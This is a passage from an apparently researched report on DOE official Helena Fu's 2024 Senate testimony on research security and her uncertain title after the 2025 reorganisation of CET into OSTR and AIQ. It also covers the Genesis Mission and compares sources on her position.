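The most hostile question Fu faced was about research security. John Barrasso, the committee's senior Republican, said that thousands of Chinese nationals worked at the laboratories. He believed most of them acted in good faith, but he feared that the Chinese government could bribe them or threaten their families. He asked why DOE still collaborated with researchers at the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of Chinese universities with close ties to the military.

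Fu first said that she had "personally worked on research security policy" at the White House under the previous administration. Her statement supports her biographies but is more modest than the account of NSPM-33 in the latest one. She then said that DOE "as a government agency" had no continuing bilateral cooperation with the seven universities. Her answer was narrower than the question, since laboratory scientists can work with individual researchers without an agreement between institutions. Barrasso did not follow up and turned to Kaushik, who said that no researcher with public funding should work with anyone at those universities.

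Fu defended what she called a "managed research environment". The laboratories screen foreign nationals before giving them access. A "risk matrix" sorts fields of technology by sensitivity and helps decide who may work on which projects. DOE also bans participation in recruitment programmes sponsored by foreign governments, and it restricts classified work much more tightly. When Hoeven suggested that China might send people to learn and then take their knowledge home, she said that access was "not a free-for-all" and that the controls continued after a researcher arrived.

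She also acknowledged that "we can't control where people go." Hoeven asked whether staff were leaving for other countries, and she replied that they were leaving for other companies, which paid much more. Gleason said the same of Oak Ridge and could not think of a specific loss to another country. Both witnesses spoke from experience and gave no figures.

Kaushik, who favoured stricter rules and did not work for DOE, said the department was ahead of other agencies and of the White House's latest guidance on NSPM-33. But he warned that a risk matrix could not be a "silver bullet", and he wanted a clearer line between open research and work that should stay closed. Fu had presented the screening as a way to protect security while keeping foreign talent. Kaushik agreed that this was possible, but thought DOE had more to do.

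The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources also printed seven pages of Fu's written answers to follow-up questions. These are similar to the prepared testimony, since officials have time to draft and clear such answers.

### What CET produced in 2024

The Senate statement describes several results from 2024. In April, DOE launched VoltAIc, an initiative to speed up permits for energy projects with AI. It included PolicyAI, a set of tools for testing how language models could help with environmental reviews. That summer, DOE signed an agreement on quantum computing with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the military. In her answers, Fu also mentioned a permitting pilot with 13 agencies and a research network on privacy technology that DOE was funding jointly with NSF.

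Other documents confirm little of this. Fu had discussed the permitting project on a podcast in May, but that was also her own account. Among the other witnesses, only Gleason supported her description of a specific piece of work, in his account of Summit, and he worked at a DOE laboratory.

The Senate statement does not separate CET's share of the work either. Fu wrote that the office worked "with and through other DOE offices", and she credited the results to the department. The clearest sign of her own role is her remark to the senators that Charles McMillan, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, had come out of retirement to work with her and the laboratories on the FASST initiative. Manchin said McMillan had been due to testify that day, but he had died in a car accident the week before.

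## Position since January 2025 in department records and press rosters

The latest published description of Fu's job is in GovCIO Media's roster of federal AI officials, *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, updated on 19 October 2026. It lists her as director of CET and says she is DOE's deputy chief AI officer "according to her LinkedIn account". It lists the chief AI officer as "Unknown". The "SI" in the title stands for "super intelligence", the term President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to use instead of "artificial intelligence".

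Both titles are hard to reconcile with earlier records. Fu had been the chief AI officer, not the deputy, and CET had disappeared from the department's organisation chart eleven months earlier. DOE does not appear to have explained publicly what either change meant for her.

### The chief AI officer post

Fu was still director of CET and chief AI officer in December 2024, according to Latitude Media's *Urgency and purpose*. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the day he took office in January 2025. A memo that April nonetheless kept the role of chief AI officer and called for a council of these officers from across the government, according to GovCIO Media.

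In summer 2025 FedScoop identified Conner Prochaska as DOE's chief AI officer. DOE's published list of senior appointments under the new energy secretary, Chris Wright, includes Prochaska as a senior adviser in the secretary's office. The chief AI officer post therefore changed hands between December 2024 and that summer.

No source gives the reason. One possible reason is that new administrations often want their own appointees in prominent jobs, and Fu was probably still a career official, since her 2019 fellowship was open only to career staff. Nothing suggests that DOE was unhappy with her work.

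Fu's LinkedIn profile lists her with a "deputy" title. She was chief AI officer until at least December 2024, so the title cannot be left over from the Biden years. If the profile is accurate, she stayed at DOE after losing the top post and worked under whoever replaced her.

Two documents from autumn 2025 also treat the chief AI officer and the director of CET as separate roles. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) describes an AI Governance Board as the main forum for coordinating AI across the department. The deputy secretary chairs the board, the chief AI officer is vice-chair, and the director of CET acts as its secretariat, preparing questions for decision and recording the results. The secretariat takes guidance from the chair and vice-chair, which would make little sense if one person were both vice-chair and secretariat.

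The plan names nobody, however, and only parts of it have been updated. It still describes a pilot programme to train 500 researchers "by 2025", a target from Biden's order, but it also refers to the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The passage on the board could date from either administration.

Under the plan, the chief AI officer keeps the power over waivers that Fu held in 2024, and also decides whether a high-impact use of AI without the required safeguards may have to stop. If Fu was only director of CET, she would have prepared the board's decisions and helped check the department's yearly inventory of its AI uses.

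The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the chief information officer's office, CET and the chief AI officer as joint leaders of AI governance. According to the strategy, DOE chose this model over "a single-point authority" to draw on more kinds of expertise and win wider support. In 2024 Fu was both director of CET and chief AI officer.

It is unclear who DOE's chief AI officer is now. GovCIO Media's roster does not mention Prochaska, but no source reports that Prochaska has left the post. DOE is not unusual, as the roster lists "Unknown" for five other agencies, including the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security.

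### The reorganisation of November 2025

CET outlasted the order that created it, and in June 2025 the new administration still planned to keep the office while cutting much of the department. Its budget request for fiscal 2026 included $2 million for CET, according to a table published by Hill Heat (2025), a website on climate politics. The table has no separate line for CET in the two previous years, so the office presumably drew on other accounts then. The same request cut the total for energy programmes, the heading that included CET, by about a quarter, from $17.1 billion to $12.9 billion.

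The strategy that autumn also lists CET among the parts of DOE working on AI. The list is not entirely reliable, since it includes the White House budget office, which is not part of the department. But CET also has specific duties in the passages on governance, so it was probably still operating.

On 20 November 2025 DOE published a new organisation chart without CET. McKenzie (2025), in *DOE Creates New Fusion Office as Part of Major Reorganization*, reported that the department had renamed CET the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps (OSTR), but FedScoop's *Energy restructure includes fusion, AI and quantum offices* treated OSTR as new and suggested that some of CET's functions might have gone to another new office, Artificial Intelligence and Quantum (AIQ). Both offices report to the under secretary for science, Darío Gil, as CET had.

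DOE did not answer FedScoop's questions about the new offices. Its press release contained only two paragraphs and a link to the chart, according to Heatmap's *11 Takeaways from the DOE’s Big Reorganization*.

Later budget documents support McKenzie's account. Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) describes OSTR's purpose as coordinating all of DOE's activities on critical and emerging technologies and guiding its research through technology roadmaps. The coordinating role is close to CET's original job. The Department of Energy's *Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps FY 2027 Congressional Justification* adds that OSTR's staff will include leads on these technologies, with help from people on loan from other programmes or the laboratories. The administration requested $3 million for OSTR, slightly more than it had requested for CET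 the year before.

FedScoop was also partly right, because AIQ took on AI and quantum computing, two of CET's four fields. The outlet noted that nobody had said what would happen to the other two, biotechnology and semiconductors. OSTR's remit seems broad enough to cover them.

No available source names a director of OSTR. Fu would now hold that title if she kept her job when the office changed its name, but DOE could have appointed a new director, left the post empty or moved her elsewhere.

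### Fu's title since the reorganisation

Two other sources from 2026 agree with GovCIO Media that Fu is director of CET. One is a January list of AI officials on the trade news site ExecutiveGov, by Host (2026), in *Top US Federal AI Officials*. The other is the department's own biography of her, which was still online in August. The evidence in order of date is:

| Date | Source | Post or office |
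|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Latitude Media | Fu is director of CET and chief AI officer |
| Summer 2025 | FedScoop | Prochaska is chief AI officer |
| October 2025 | Department of Energy, AI strategy | CET still exists; the chief AI officer is a separate role |
| November 2025 | DOE organisation chart, as reported by McKenzie | CET is gone; OSTR and AIQ appear |
| January 2026 | Host | Fu is director of CET |
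| August 2026 (stored copy) | Department of Energy, biography | Fu is director of CET |
| October 2026 | GovCIO Media | Fu is director of CET and deputy chief AI officer; the chief is unknown |

Three sources suggest that Fu still runs CET, but one chart conflicts with them. The three are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each could contain a title from before the reorganisation.

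The chart is the most authoritative source on which offices exist, since the department's leadership issued it. It is much less useful for tracking people, because it does not show where the staff of a renamed office went and came with almost no explanation.

The biography is also official, but it is undated, and DOE has probably not revised it for some time. The caption to Fu's photograph still uses the singular "Technology", as the first announcement of the office did in 2023. DOE does not always check such pages closely. Its page for the revived Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office gives the contact as "The Office of Placeholder", evidently template text that nobody replaced.

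Host's list dates from January 2026, but its information on Fu is older. The latest event in her entry is her September 2024 Senate testimony, the source of its statement that DOE ran two of the world's fastest supercomputers and was developing a third. By September 2025, DOE was running the three fastest, according to the department's AI strategy. Several other entries describe work from the second half of 2025, so Host had newer material on some officials but apparently none on Fu. The list shows little more than that a trade reporter still associated her with CET in January 2026.

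The remaining source is Fu's LinkedIn profile, which GovCIO Media cites. Fu knows her own job, and profiles can be more current than official documents. According to the same roster, the Interior Department's compliance plan lists Jay McMaster as chief AI officer, but McMaster's profile has shown a different title since February 2026. However, people often leave old titles on their profiles for months after a change, and the roster does not give the date of Fu's last edit.

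The October date does not prove that GovCIO Media had just looked at Fu's profile. The outlet must have revised its DOE entry after November 2025, because the entry mentions a programme that began that month, but it could have added that mention without rechecking the sentence about Fu.

The deputy title is therefore better supported than "Director of CET", and it is evidence that she stayed at DOE for some time after losing the chief's post. "Director of CET" may use the old name of a renamed office, or the title may be out of date. None of the sources reports that she has left the department or taken a new post.

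### The Genesis Mission and AIQ

The programme GovCIO Media mentions is the Genesis Mission, now DOE's main effort in AI for science. Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025, four days after the reorganisation, according to a department press release reposted by Fermilab (2025). Gil, a former head of research at IBM, became its director while remaining under secretary for science.

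*Under Secretary Gil's Letter to the Community* told staff that the mission would connect the laboratories' supercomputers, AI systems and scientific instruments, and later quantum computers, in a single platform. Scientists would use it to build large data sets, train AI models on them and work on a set of difficult problems in science, energy and national security. The mission aims to double the productivity and influence of American research within ten years, and of the laboratories' own research within five.

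Much of this resembles FASST, the plan Fu had presented to the Senate in 2024. Gil's letter also compares the mission to the Manhattan Project. A month after the 2024 election, Fu had said that the scale and urgency of that comparison resonated with her. Gil also explained where the comparison fails. The government ran the Manhattan Project alone and in secret, but the Genesis Mission needs private partners because companies now spend far more on AI computing than the government does. The similarities suggest that the department's ideas changed less than its leadership did, but they do not show that Fu helped plan the mission.

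AIQ is responsible for delivering it. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $1.2 billion for the office, which had no funding of its own in 2025 or 2026. Most of the activities it describes concern new AI supercomputers, including machines at Argonne and Oak Ridge. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), prepared for a June hearing with Wright, covers this request along with the rest of the department's budget.

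The request for AIQ is 400 times the one for OSTR because AIQ would buy and run expensive machines, while OSTR, like CET before it, coordinates the work of others. Most of the new money for AI would therefore go to an office that no source connects with Fu.

The $1.2 billion is only part of the mission's budget. Most of the mission's funding so far has come from DOE's regular appropriations, including money for work the Office of Science was already funding, and from the laboratories' own research funds, according to *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. A 2025 budget law added $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the National Nuclear Security Administration.

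The Genesis Mission is funded largely from existing budgets. In November 2026 Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to it, Zhang reported in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). By then the mission's first-year cohort had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

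Fu's role in this work, if any, is unknown. Neither Gil's letter nor the budget request for AIQ mentions her, but that means little, because the request names no staff and the letter is mostly about Gil's own career and aims. AIQ is supposed to work closely with OSTR. If Fu is still in her old office under its new name, she may handle some of the mission's work.
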